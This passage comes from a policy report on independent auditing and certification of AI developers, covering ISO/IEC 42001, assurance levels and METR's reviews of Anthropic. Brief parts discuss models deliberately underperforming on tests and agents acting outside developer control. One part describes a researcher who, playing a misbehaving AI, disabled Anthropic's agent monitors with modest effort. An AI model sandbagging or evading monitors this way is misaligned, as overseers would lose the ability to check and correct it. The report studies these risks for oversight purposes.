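The UN came closer to mentioning audits in the Global Digital Compact, adopted in September 2024. In it, member states called on digital technology companies to develop accountability frameworks that include "auditable public reports". The passage covers online safety in general, not only frontier AI. It also shares the weakness of the early AI principles, because a report can be auditable without ever being audited. The compact is not legally binding.

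Its section on AI led to two new bodies, a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a 40-member scientific panel meant to supply evidence. In its first report, in July 2026, the panel warned that by the time evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it. The panel also found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling the agents lagged behind. Its chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, decided against policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the panel's work, so the panel did not call for audits. It plans a shorter paper on how well different governance instruments work, which would be a natural place to compare audits with the alternatives.

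The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 member states were invited, along with companies, researchers and campaigners. More than 1,500 written submissions came in beforehand. Governments ranked building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Tanner and colleagues describe speeches on safety, human oversight and access to AI, but no agreement on audits. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a pledge on child safety and called for data centres to run on renewable energy by 2030.

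Two weeks later, policy experts and officials met at a separate forum to discuss the summer's summits. They generally agreed that independent evaluation was needed in addition to the work of the government institutes, and complained that they could see little of how frontier developers reduce risks beyond what the companies publish. Several wanted continuous assessment, because models keep changing after release. Their views were closer to a call for independent audits than anything the governments agreed in Geneva, but they came from a private discussion whose participants remain anonymous. The Global Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

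## December 2023 to 2026: standards that an organisation can be certified against

The governments that met in New Delhi and Geneva let companies decide whether to bring in auditors. Companies that wanted an audit could already use ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. Two international standards bodies, ISO and the IEC, published it on 18 December 2023, seven weeks after the G7 leaders agreed on their code. A company that meets the standard can pay an outside firm to check its work and issue a certificate.

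This gives an auditor much more to check against than the White House pledge, the G7 code or the Seoul commitments do. The criteria are in writing, and the auditors have their own rules to follow and return every year. But the auditors examine how a company manages its AI, and they may never test a model. ISO (2023) describes the standard as a way to manage risks across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". The text costs 225 Swiss francs, so most customers who see a certificate have probably never read its criteria.

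### What the standard requires

The standard itself, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), has seven groups of requirements for a company's management system.

| Group | What the company has to do |
|---|---|
| Context | Work out its role (it might develop AI, sell it or only use it), whom its AI affects, and which parts of the business the system will cover |
| Leadership | Have top managers adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities |
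| Planning | Decide which risks are acceptable, assess the risks, choose measures against them, and assess effects on people and society |
| Support | Provide the staff, skills and records that the system needs |
| Operation | Carry out the plans and assessments |
| Performance evaluation | Monitor results, run internal audits and have top managers review the system |
| Improvement | Correct failures and remove their causes |

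ISO's standards for quality and information security use the same seven headings, so a company that already follows one of them can add AI to its existing routine. ISO/IEC 42001 is also now a European standard, CEN's *Information technology* (2026), though this does not make it compulsory.

The planning requirements matter most for safety. A company must assess the possible consequences for individuals and societies, as well as for itself, and how likely they are. It must design its method so that repeated assessments give consistent and comparable results, and consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. Designated managers then approve the risks that remain.

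The company also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, a gap the standard shares with NIST's framework. A company that tolerates harmful advice in one in fifty conversations can meet the standard if it reached that figure through a proper process and no law forbids it.

### Thirty-eight controls, and how to leave them out

An annex to the standard lists 38 controls, or measures that change a risk or keep it under control. RiskProfs' *ISO 42001 Annex A Controls List* gives their nine subjects: policies, responsibilities, resources, impact assessments, system development, data, transparency, responsible use, and relations with suppliers and other third parties. A company does not have to adopt all 38 controls, as Mohandas explains in an introduction to the annex.

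A company first decides what to do about each risk and which controls this requires. It then compares its choices with the annex to check that it has not overlooked anything, and adds its own controls if the annex is not enough. Finally, it writes a "statement of applicability", which gives its reason for including or leaving out each control. It can leave a control out if, for example, it found the control unnecessary in its risk assessment and no outside rule requires it.

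A standard meant for everyone from a sole trader to a frontier developer needs some flexibility. A shop that rents a finished chatbot has little use for controls on training data. But a company can use the exclusions to avoid work. An expert quoted in SureCloud's *ISO 42001 Annex A Controls* regularly sees companies pair a strong AI policy with a statement that marks half the annex "not applicable" without evidence. SureCloud sells compliance software and gains if companies worry about this, but the same expert adds that auditors always check the statement first.

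Customers are less able to notice. The certificate identifies the version of the statement behind it, but the company only has to make its list of controls available to interested parties "as appropriate". Two companies could therefore hold the same certificate with very different safeguards.

### One chatbot, from application to renewal

Certifiers follow two further standards. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to audits of all management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, from July 2025, adds rules for AI. *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist for certifiers from India's accreditation body, NABCB, sets out both standards clause by clause.

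Suppose a company sells a chatbot that answers questions for online shops and a product that ranks job applicants, and it wants a certificate for the chatbot only.

1. The company proposes a scope, which is the chatbot and the team that builds and runs it. The certifier can accept a single product line but must make sure that the scope takes in every significant process and risk connected with it. If the two products share a database, the company has to include that link in its risk assessment. The certifier then calculates how long the audit should take and may not shorten it.

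2. The company declares anything it cannot show the auditors, such as source code or raw data. The certifier decides whether it can do the job without this material. If not, the audit has to wait until the company arranges access.

3. In stage 1, the auditors read the company's policy, risk assessment, statement of applicability and other documents. They report on whether the company is ready, and it can fix weak points before they return.

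4. In stage 2, the auditors check whether the company does what its documents describe. They interview staff, watch them work and read records. The rules leave room for other methods, so the auditors could test the chatbot, but they do not have to. The company knows the dates and the auditors' names in advance and can object to an auditor if it has a valid reason.

5. The auditors record every failure to meet a requirement as a "nonconformity", with the evidence for it. An example would be a new version of the chatbot that went out without the approval demanded by the company's own procedure. The auditors may not suggest a cause or a remedy. If a nonconformity is major, meaning that it casts doubt on whether the system works, the company has to correct it and the certifier has to verify the correction before granting a certificate. For a minor one, an acceptable plan is enough. If the certifier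 cannot verify a major correction within six months, it has to repeat stage 2.

6. Somebody who took no part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate. It shows the scope and the expiry date, along with a notice that it does not authorise the company to label its products.

7. The auditors return at least once a year for a surveillance audit. They can look at less than the whole system, but they must review complaints, changes and earlier nonconformities. The certifier can also visit at short notice to investigate a complaint.

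8. In the third year, the auditors check all the requirements again before the certificate expires. A company that seriously or persistently fails to meet them can lose its certificate sooner, as can one that refuses the yearly visits.

Auditors look at samples, so they can miss problems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company released 40 versions of the chatbot in a year, four of them without approval, and that the auditors check eight at random. The chance that all eight were approved is (36/40) × (35/39) × ... × (29/33), or about 39%. The auditors have to warn the company about this uncertainty at the closing meeting and again in their report. Customers do not normally see the report, because the certifier must keep it confidential unless the company agrees to share it.

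### What the certificate tells a customer

| Claim about the chatbot maker | Does the certificate support it? |
|---|---|
| It has a process for assessing the chatbot's risks, and followed it in the cases the auditors saw | Yes |
| Its managers considered the remaining risks and accepted them | Yes |
| It had dealt with the problems the auditors found | Yes for major ones; for minor ones it may only have had a plan |
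| The remaining risks are small | No, because the company decides how much risk is acceptable |
| The chatbot's answers are safe | No, because the auditors need not test them |
| The company obeys the law | No; the auditors look at whether its system can keep it within the law, but do not audit its legal compliance |
| It manages the recruitment tool well | No, because the tool is outside the scope |

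The audit still covers more than paperwork. Under the rules in NABCB's checklist, auditors must determine whether the system is effective, whether the company has identified the controls it needs, and whether it has achieved its objectives. If the company aimed to answer 95% of questions about refunds correctly, the auditors should ask for the figures, although the company chose both the objective and the 95% target. This goes further than the outside review in Anthropic's safety framework, which covered only procedure.

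A narrow scope also changes who has to take responsibility. The standard requires commitment from "top management", meaning the people who run whichever part of the company the management system covers. The head of the chatbot division could satisfy the requirement even if the chief executive had not read the risk assessment.

The chatbot maker must not suggest that the certificate covers its recruitment tool or that the chatbot itself has passed a test, and the certifier has to act if it does. Customers may still misunderstand a logo at the bottom of a website. They can ask the certifier what the certificate covers and whether it is still valid, and the certifier must normally answer.

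If a frontier developer's certificate covers only the products on sale, it leaves out training new models and using them in-house, so these are the first things to look for in the scope.

Some certification schemes test products. ISO/IEC (2025) allows such a scheme to count an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as part of its evidence, so that a company does not have to repeat the same checks. The certificate alone does not give the company the right to put a mark of conformity on its chatbot.

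American sites certified under ISO 14001, the environmental counterpart of ISO/IEC 42001, cut their emissions more than uncertified sites, which gives some reason to expect management certificates to do good. But the filters and repairs that reduce a plant's pollution usually keep working, whereas an AI company can apply the same careful process to two successive models and get a much more dangerous result the second time, because the second model can do more. A study of whether ISO/IEC 42001 reduces harm would also need a substitute for the public register of toxic releases, such as a count of AI failures gathered in the same way from companies with and without certificates.

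### Who checks the certifiers

Companies pay their certifiers and can change them, so the conflict of interest seen in Gujarat also exists here. ISO/IEC 17021-1 deals with part of it by barring certifiers from advising clients on their management systems or carrying out their internal audits. A certifier's staff should normally wait two years before auditing a company they have advised, and the certifier has to show that financial pressure does not affect its decisions.

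ISO (2025) presents ISO/IEC 42006 as a necessary supplement to these rules because auditors of AI management need specialised knowledge. The standard extends the ban on advice to information security, data protection and risk management. A certifier cannot avoid the ban on internal audits by calling them inspections or assessments. It also cannot outsource the certification work, and it needs insurance or similar cover in proportion to its clients' turnover. A certifier with a frontier developer as a client could therefore need a lot of cover.

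Each auditor must have four years of work experience in information technology or data protection, at least one year of experience related to AI, 24 hours of relevant training, and recent practice in auditing management systems. The team as a whole must understand machine learning and bias, and be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the part of the management system that failed.

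These requirements are reasonable for auditing a chatbot maker's procedures, but rather low for judging whether a frontier developer has properly tested whether its models can help with biological weapons. The certifier must, however, also find people who know the client's particular field. Experience is still scarce. The leader of an audit team should have taken part in at least three audits under ISO/IEC 42001, but until the end of 2027, three information security audits are enough.

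An accreditation body, such as NABCB in India or UKAS in the United Kingdom, checks and accredits the certifier that issues the chatbot maker's certificate. In NABCB's checklist, the certifier names the document that covers each requirement, and NABCB's assessors mark whether it complies. They can also watch audits. ANSI, the American standards institute, explains in *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015* that without common rules, the result of an audit could depend heavily on who carried it out.

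Accreditation is a stronger check than most Gujarat auditors faced before the trial, because an accreditation body regularly examines how the certifier works. But it lacks the unannounced rechecks of the Gujarat reform. The certifier and its client must agree to any observer in advance, so auditors are likely to work more carefully than usual while observed.

The chain also formed slowly. ISO/IEC 42006 appeared 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001, the standard it supports, so the first certifiers had general rules but none specific to AI. In 2025, seven certifiers in a UKAS pilot were close to accreditation and 12 more were applying. UKAS gave its first such accreditation to BSI, Britain's national standards body, which also sells certification. BSI (2025) announced this on 17 November, nearly two years after ISO/IEC 42001 came out, and already had Dutch accreditation. An American accreditation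 followed in March 2026, according to BSI (2026).

ISOQAR, another certifier in the UKAS pilot, had its accreditation by the same month, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation for AI management* (2026). LRQA has also announced its accreditation. The pilot has since ended and applications remain open, according to UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*. These figures suggest that certifiers expect plenty of customers, but they don't show how many companies hold a certificate.

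A certifier can operate without accreditation, and a hurried buyer may not notice that it is missing. BSI's announcement, *BSI first to gain UKAS and RvA accreditation to certify ISO/IEC 42001*, warns of a possible "wild west" of unchecked AI auditors. BSI would gain if customers avoided its unaccredited competitors, but its warning is still sensible, because buyers can judge a certificate from an unchecked firm only by that firm's reputation.

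### AIUC-1 and testing every quarter

AIUC-1 is a certification standard for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as issuing refunds or changing software with little supervision. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, it includes technical tests. In 2026 AIUC, the company behind the standard, announced a joint offering with the AICPA, the American accountants' institute. Desai describes the offering as pairing AIUC-1 with SOC 2 examinations, in which accountants report on a company's controls, such as those for security and confidentiality.

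The two complement each other quite well. In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant could confirm that only authorised staff can change an agent's instructions, and a technical test could show whether a stranger can get the agent to ignore those instructions. A customer wants to know both. Desai similarly argues that assessments need both people who understand how models behave and people experienced in examining controls and evidence, and that neither group is automatically qualified to do the other's work.

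Testers repeat the tests every quarter. If a fault appears at a random time and the next test is sure to find it, it goes unnoticed for half the interval between tests on average, which is about six weeks with quarterly tests and six months with yearly ones. The advantage over ISO/IEC 42001 is probably larger than this, because a yearly surveillance audit need not test the product. A company that updates its agent every week will still run many versions that nobody outside the company has tested.

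Testing more often does not reveal weaknesses that the tests don't cover. If testers try to extract customer data from an agent but never try to make it send money to the wrong account, the agent can pass every quarter and still be vulnerable to the second attack.

Most of the people who recommend these schemes also sell them. Desai's firm, Schellman, was one of the seven certifiers in the first group of the UKAS pilot, and many of the AICPA's members earn fees from SOC 2 examinations. Desai still warns that, even with better methods, results are credible only if the assessors are competent and independent, and worries that expensive assessments would shut out smaller developers. Quarterly testing adds to the cost, though a small company with a single agent might need less of it than one with fifty.

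### The British plan for a profession

Certificates are only useful if enough people can do the audits. In September 2025 the UK's technology department, DSIT, published the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, a plan to improve the supply of auditors. DSIT uses "assurance" for any work that measures an AI system's trustworthiness and communicates the result, so the term covers audits, evaluations and software tools. It counted 524 companies in the British assurance market, with about 12,500 employees and £1.01 billion in gross value added (roughly, their contribution to the economy) in 2024. Independent providers made up a relatively small part of the market.

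DSIT named four problems:

- Quality is hard to judge. Certificates of skill in AI assurance existed, but no organisation with UKAS accreditation issued them. DSIT also cited a World Privacy Forum report which found that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.
- Skills are scarce, because the work draws on machine learning, law, governance and standards, and there is no clear route into it.
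- Companies withhold information from assessors. Some want to protect trade secrets, while others do not know how much an assessor needs and are afraid of sharing too much.
- New tests lag behind new AI capabilities, with weak incentives to pay for research and few places for developers and assessors to work on it together.

It then considered three ways to raise quality.

| Option | What an outside body would approve | DSIT's main concern |
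|---|---|---|
| Professionalisation | Individual assessors, by certifying or registering them | Too few courses, and no agreement on where the profession begins and ends |
| Process certification | A particular method, such as a bias audit | Slow and expensive, and it could suggest that experts agree on a method when they do not |
| Accreditation | The firm that does the work | Too few standards to accredit firms against |

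DSIT chose to start with individuals rather than methods, although it thought a regulated professional body would be premature. Its doubts about certifying methods were well founded. One comparable process in cybersecurity takes six months to a year on average, by which time an AI test could be out of date, and many firms had opted out because of the cost. A qualified person can change methods when the models change.

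The audited company usually chooses and pays the auditor, a weakness in the plan that is not among the four problems and that better training will not fix. In Gujarat, auditors made up readings even though they were qualified and licensed. A profession can help if it expels members who write false reports. BCS, the British institute for IT professionals, expects practitioners to follow a code of ethics and had called for a register of them. BCS has an interest in such a register because professional bodies could run it. Somebody would also need to look for breaches of the code.

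DSIT commissioned research with the Alan Turing Institute on what AI auditors need to know. It found that governance auditors needed more skill in leadership and strategy, while technical assessors needed deeper knowledge of complex systems. Both needed to be able to judge effects on society as well as technical compliance. Firms mostly trained their own auditors because outside courses were expensive and of little practical use.

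The UK government promised a consortium to develop the profession, a skills framework, and a study of what information assessors need. It also promised an £11 million fund for new methods, with applications due to open in spring 2026. The roadmap directs the fund at the risks of highly capable AI, while the government's summary mentions a focus on eight sectors of the industrial strategy. One fund could cover both, but £11 million would be a small budget for that. That government left office in 2026, so the rest of the plan depends on its successor.

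On 18 August 2026, UKAS accredited PECB, a company that certifies individuals, to certify people who set up or audit management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. PECB (2026) says it was the first in the world to receive this accreditation. This begins to close one of the gaps, because employers can now ask for a certificate of skill from an issuer that UKAS has checked. But the certificates concern management systems, so they will do little for the shortage of people who can test a model.

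ISO/IEC 42006 already partly addresses access to information. If a company withholds material that an auditor needs to do the job, the auditor must refuse to proceed. The rule does not specify what a company must show, and a certifier that refuses may lose the client to a less strict competitor. DSIT wanted the consortium to work towards a shared list of what assessors need. Such a list would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient certifier.

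### Singapore's pairs of testers and companies

Singapore started with testing. Its AI Verify Foundation launched a Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025, which DSIT cites as an example of other countries funding research on assurance. The pilot paired assurance providers with organisations using generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). Its aim was to turn emerging habits of technical testing into shared practice.

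Pairing companies with outside testers went further than the software Singapore launched in 2022, which companies used to test their own systems. An outside tester working on a real application can also find faults that a test of the model alone would miss. The pairing produces evaluations, but these need criteria before they can support an audit. Auditors under ISO/IEC 42001 have requirements to apply but do not have to test anything, so the evaluations and the requirements could be used together.

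## 2025 and 2026: what a rigorous audit of a frontier developer requires, and what has been done

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed an audit of frontier developers that would combine technical tests with written requirements. A third party with "deep, secure access to non-public information" would check whether a developer's safety and security claims are true and judge the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards.

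The second task prevents a company from passing by claiming very little. But it depends on detailed, widely accepted criteria, which the researchers admit don't exist yet for frontier AI. Auditors would have to assemble criteria from laws, international standards, industry practice and the company's own policies, with experts filling the gaps.

### Why the audit covers the whole company

The proposal covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended system behavior; theft of or tampering with models and data; and harms that arise from how people use AI, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Brundage and colleagues compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents and found that it covered all of them except those that did not involve frontier AI or did little harm. This check is useful, but it can't test whether the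 list covers kinds of harm that haven't happened yet.

An auditor who looked only at a company's best-known product could be right about the product and wrong about the company. The researchers describe four ways this can happen:

- The company has other models. A developer usually runs many at once, including test versions, custom versions for large customers and in-house tools with wider permissions than the public product.
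- The product changes. A new tool or a looser filter can alter what a system does even if the model underneath stays the same.
- Safe parts can make an unsafe whole. A model that refuses a dangerous request in a chat may still cause harm when it works through a long task with several software tools.
- The weak point is elsewhere. A company can protect its public service well and leave its model weights exposed. Thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers, and anyone who steals a model can run it without the company's safeguards.

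The auditor would examine computing hardware and governance as well as models. Records of how a company used its chips can reveal a large training run that the company did not disclose, and interviews can reveal that staff are under pressure to finish safety reports before a launch. Both help the auditor decide how far to trust the company's documents.

Publishing more information would help, but the researchers expect private information to become more important over time. Companies may use their most dangerous models only in-house, where outsiders cannot test them. Systems are also becoming harder to judge from their answers alone, and a capable model might deliberately do badly in a test. Someone reading a published test result also cannot tell whether the company left out a worse one.

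Brundage and colleagues want private firms and non-profits to do most of the auditing, under public oversight. They argue that most governments struggle to hire enough specialists and keep up with the technology, and that putting one institution in charge of all AI oversight would concentrate power. At least one government is an exception on hiring. By the researchers' own figures, the UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, while METR has between 21 and 50 employees.

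### Four levels of assurance

The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, and its cost estimates for them are very rough.

| Level | Time | What the auditor can see | What the auditor takes on trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off; some internal documents; a few key staff | Most of what the company states | $300,000 to $600,000 |
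| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Part of how models reach their answers; full safety documents; samples of logs; staff from several departments | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Everything, including model weights, and major decisions as the company makes them | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
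| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

An audit's AAL describes how confident the auditor is, not how safe the company is. An AAL-3 audit could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor. The numbering could easily confuse people, since AAL-1 sounds like the highest level but is the lowest.

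At AAL-1, the auditor is expected to notice a missing safeguard or a document that contradicts the company's policy, but is not expected to detect that staff ignore the company's documents. Some standards in other fields would not count work this light as an audit. The researchers include it because it is still better evidence than a company's self-assessment.

At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself, including by repeating some of the company's own tests and checking that the model it examines is the one customers use. Such an audit should catch carelessness and cherry-picked results but could miss a training run the company had hidden.

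At AAL-3, auditors may examine anything, and they monitor continuously for changes. Their conclusions lapse automatically when something important changes, and the audited company may not fund the audit. A very suspicious reader would still have doubts, because a company could tamper with the monitoring equipment or collude with others.

AAL-4 borrows from the verification of arms control treaties. Several teams with no shared dependencies would check the company, and whistleblowers could earn rewards for reporting hidden computing power. The researchers think the United States and China might need audits like this to trust that the other is complying with a safety agreement.

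They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January they thought AAL-1 was achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026, given some investment. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

### One claim at each level

Suppose a company announces that its safeguards block help with biological weapons. The auditor first has to find out what the company means by this. Say the company agrees that its public chatbot should stop at least 999 of every 1,000 serious attempts to get such help. The numbers in this example are invented.

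At AAL-1, a team spends three weeks making 300 attempts, and the safeguards stop every one. A filter that failed once in 500 attempts, twice as often as promised, would still have a 55% chance of stopping all 300 (0.998 to the power of 300). The team also switches the filters off to see how the model answers without them. The closer these answers come to expert instructions, the more the filters matter. The team can conclude that it found no way to get serious help from this version of the chatbot in three weeks. It relies on the company's word that every customer gets the same filters.

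At AAL-2, the auditors have months and make 3,000 attempts. A filter that failed once in 500 attempts would now have only about a 0.2% chance of passing them all. The auditors also repeat some of the company's tests, check sample logs to see whether the filters were running, and ask staff whether anybody left out an embarrassing result. They can conclude that the filters probably met the target and that the company followed its rules when it released the chatbot. They could still miss an unfiltered version that the company gave to one research customer.

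An AAL-3 audit would cover that version, because the auditors can look at every model. If the company loosened a filter in March, the auditors would find out that month, and their earlier conclusion would no longer be valid. At AAL-4, they could also rule out the possibility that the company was secretly running an unfiltered copy and hiding it with false records.

The higher levels mostly protect the auditor from being misled and do less to address the limits of testing. Even if a company passed at AAL-4, someone could invent a new way past its filters the next month. For this claim, the step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 is probably the most valuable, since carelessness is likely to be more common than elaborate fraud.

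### Money, shares and job offers

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties to AI companies, and lead auditors to own no shares in a company they audit. The second rule can be hard to follow because many of the people who understand frontier AI used to work for a developer and were partly paid in shares, which former employees of a private company often cannot sell quickly. The researchers would let such people help with an audit if they disclosed their shares and did not lead it.

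They also propose cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. If a long wait would exclude too many experts, a recent employee could work on one narrow technical question under supervision. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop around for an auditor who asks for less. OpenAI has published excerpts from the agreements it uses for testing before release.

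An auditor who depends on one client has a strong reason to please it. In other industries, rules often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. A firm that audited only six frontier developers and charged them equally would get about 17% of its fees from each, exceeding both thresholds. The researchers suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, or that auditors could take on other kinds of work.

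None of this changes who pays the auditors. In the Gujarat trial, auditors reported more honestly under a package of reforms that included payment from a central fund. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, regulators, business customers and an industry levy as possible sources of money, and wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. They find insurers promising because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. But some insurers have started to exclude harm caused by AI from their policies, and an insurer that does not cover a disaster has little reason to pay for an audit of the risk.

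Others want new ways to pay for assessments. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* describes the current arrangements as unsustainable. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, from September 2026, proposes that one body accredit and fund evaluators. The federation complains that safety claims still rest "entirely" on tests by the companies or by vendors they select. This fairly describes the private market but is slightly too strong, since government institutes also test models.

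The auditors would also need oversight. Brundage and colleagues suggest a body like the one that has overseen auditors of American public companies since the Enron accounting scandal. The new body could inspect audits, sometimes by having a second team repeat them, and withdraw an auditor's credentials.

### A standard for independence, and its critics

Eight organisations, including METR and AVERI, the institute Brundage directs, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. The forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. Evaluators' payment may not depend on the results, and they must disclose conflicts of interest and be free to choose their methods.

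In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1 has serious loopholes. In an invented example, a man co-founds an AI company with his sister, and their father invests in it. The man gives his shares to his sister and leaves to start an evaluation group, which their father's charity funds. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary, with enough shares to replace the ones he gave up.

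According to Bak-Coleman, AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. The standard also allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The cooling-off periods that Brundage and colleagues recommend would close some of these gaps if they covered job offers. A requirement that donors disclose their stakes would be easy to add.

The most difficult problem on Bak-Coleman's list is future access. An evaluator who publishes a harsh report may never get to test the developer's next model, and no disclosure form can fix that. Groups that exist mainly to test unreleased models are more exposed to this risk than others. In a discussion of *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, writes that losing official relationships with developers would be unwelcome but "by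 no means an existential threat" to the organisation.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, after the heads of several frontier developers had called for outside evaluators to work inside their companies, more than 100 researchers and other specialists signed an open letter on how this should be done. The letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), sets out five conditions. Brundage signed it, as did Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), both in a personal capacity. It overlaps a good deal with the January proposal but differs in some significant ways.

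| Subject | The open letter | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ties to the company | No ownership or control by a frontier developer, no other significant business with it, and no payment that depends on findings | Similar, plus cooling-off periods and limits on dependence on one client |
| Number of evaluators | Several organisations, free to explain where they disagree | A lead auditor who takes responsibility, with subcontractors; several separate teams at the highest level |
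| Access | The same as the company's own senior risk staff | More access at higher assurance levels |
| Publication | Findings and evidence, after redactions with a time limit | The full report for the board, and at least a summary for the public |
| Retaliation | Protection against lawsuits and loss of funding | Legal protection for auditors who follow good practice |
| Criteria | None | Written criteria, fixed in advance |

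The letter's conditions on access and publication are stricter than the January proposal's. An evaluator who can see what senior staff see already has more access than an AAL-1 auditor needs. But a company could meet all five of the letter's conditions and receive several excellent reports without a verdict on whether it had met a standard, so in that respect the letter describes evaluation rather than the kind of audit in the January proposal.

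Using several evaluators is sensible when experts disagree about how to measure a risk. It could also let a company cite whichever report it liked best, so somebody would still have to weigh the reports against each other. A lead auditor solves this, but the audit then relies heavily on one organisation's judgement.

Three days earlier, the CDT had published *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, which warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or "do more to protect AI companies than people". Brundage and colleagues share all three concerns. They want audits to cover whole companies and to include harms such as self-harm and dependence on chatbots, and they oppose giving developers broad legal protection in return for shallow audits. The two differ in emphasis, because the CDT is concerned with every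 kind of AI system, including simple ones in ordinary use. An audit of a frontier developer would not reveal whether an employer had used its model to screen job applicants unfairly.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best-documented outside reviews so far are METR's. In October 2025, METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would sabotage its work or contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own. Anthropic called the risk very low but not negligible. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions. This let METR judge whether the public version left out anything important. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits.

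METR did the same for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. It reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report, from 11 February and 3 March. METR (2026) published both reviews, with an appendix on how they differed, and promised a further review if the final public report changed in a way that affected its opinion. The second review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly but could improve the report with more analysis in places.

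Publishing both reviews is a good safeguard. A company should be able to correct mistakes and improve its argument, but without both reviews, readers might see only the polished version and never learn what the reviewers first thought.

A review in May was much less favourable. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim. The reviewers had again seen private material. METR (2026) published an original and an updated review, and expected Anthropic to revise its public report.

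This doesn't mean that METR found the risk to be high, since a conclusion can be true even if the argument for it is weak. But the review is some evidence against the fear that evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill will always review it favorably. It is only one case, and Anthropic has been more open to outside review than most developers, so it may have been less likely to punish a critic.

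In all three reviews, METR judged an argument that Anthropic wrote. An auditor who starts with a company's own account may overlook a danger that the company never thought of. The reviews also covered only particular risks, so they provide little evidence about, for example, whether Anthropic protects its customers' data.

### Four companies and a researcher on the inside

METR began its most ambitious project in February 2026, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI participating. It examined whether the AI agents that these companies use in-house could start acting outside their developers' control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers 16 February to 16 March. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, none of the companies had redacted information important to its conclusions. This statement is useful because METR has seen the redacted material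 and readers cannot.

It was also a step forward for Google, which had often mentioned outside testers without naming them, and for Meta, whose record on outside assessment Brundage and colleagues described as variable. SpaceX, the owner of xAI, did not participate.

A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic, with access to its internal systems, testing the software that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents for severe misbehaviour. The researcher played the part of a misbehaving AI model and disabled or fooled the monitors "with modest effort", according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026).

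METR nevertheless concluded that current models would find this very hard, because they usually write out their reasoning as they work and monitors can read it. If the monitors had also read the researcher's notes, they would have caught the plan almost immediately. This conclusion is plausible, but it may not hold for later models if they can work out the same attack without writing it down.

The project went beyond AAL-1 in some respects, because METR looked at several companies' in-house systems and one of its researchers worked on site. It still fell far short of a full AAL-2 audit of any of the four companies, because such an audit would also cover security, misuse and governance. The project also did not judge whether any company had complied with a standard.

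METR also evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. Among other private evaluators, Apollo Research mostly looks for deception and SecureBio for biological risks, while Transluce examines models' internal workings. At the end of 2025, test periods rarely lasted longer than a few weeks and often lasted only days. Companies sometimes changed a model during testing, which made earlier results useless, and they often refused to promise not to train on the evaluators' questions. Brundage and colleagues knew of no Chinese models that outsiders had tested before release.

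### What the companies promise

Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety frameworks from 2025 promised less outside review than the companies have since allowed in practice.

Outside review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report was allowed but not required. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that helps choose its board, may request such a review. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the trust had not done so and recommends that it do so next time. METR's criticism of the February report had given the trust an obvious reason to request one. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks more broadly whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluators will produce meaningful oversight.

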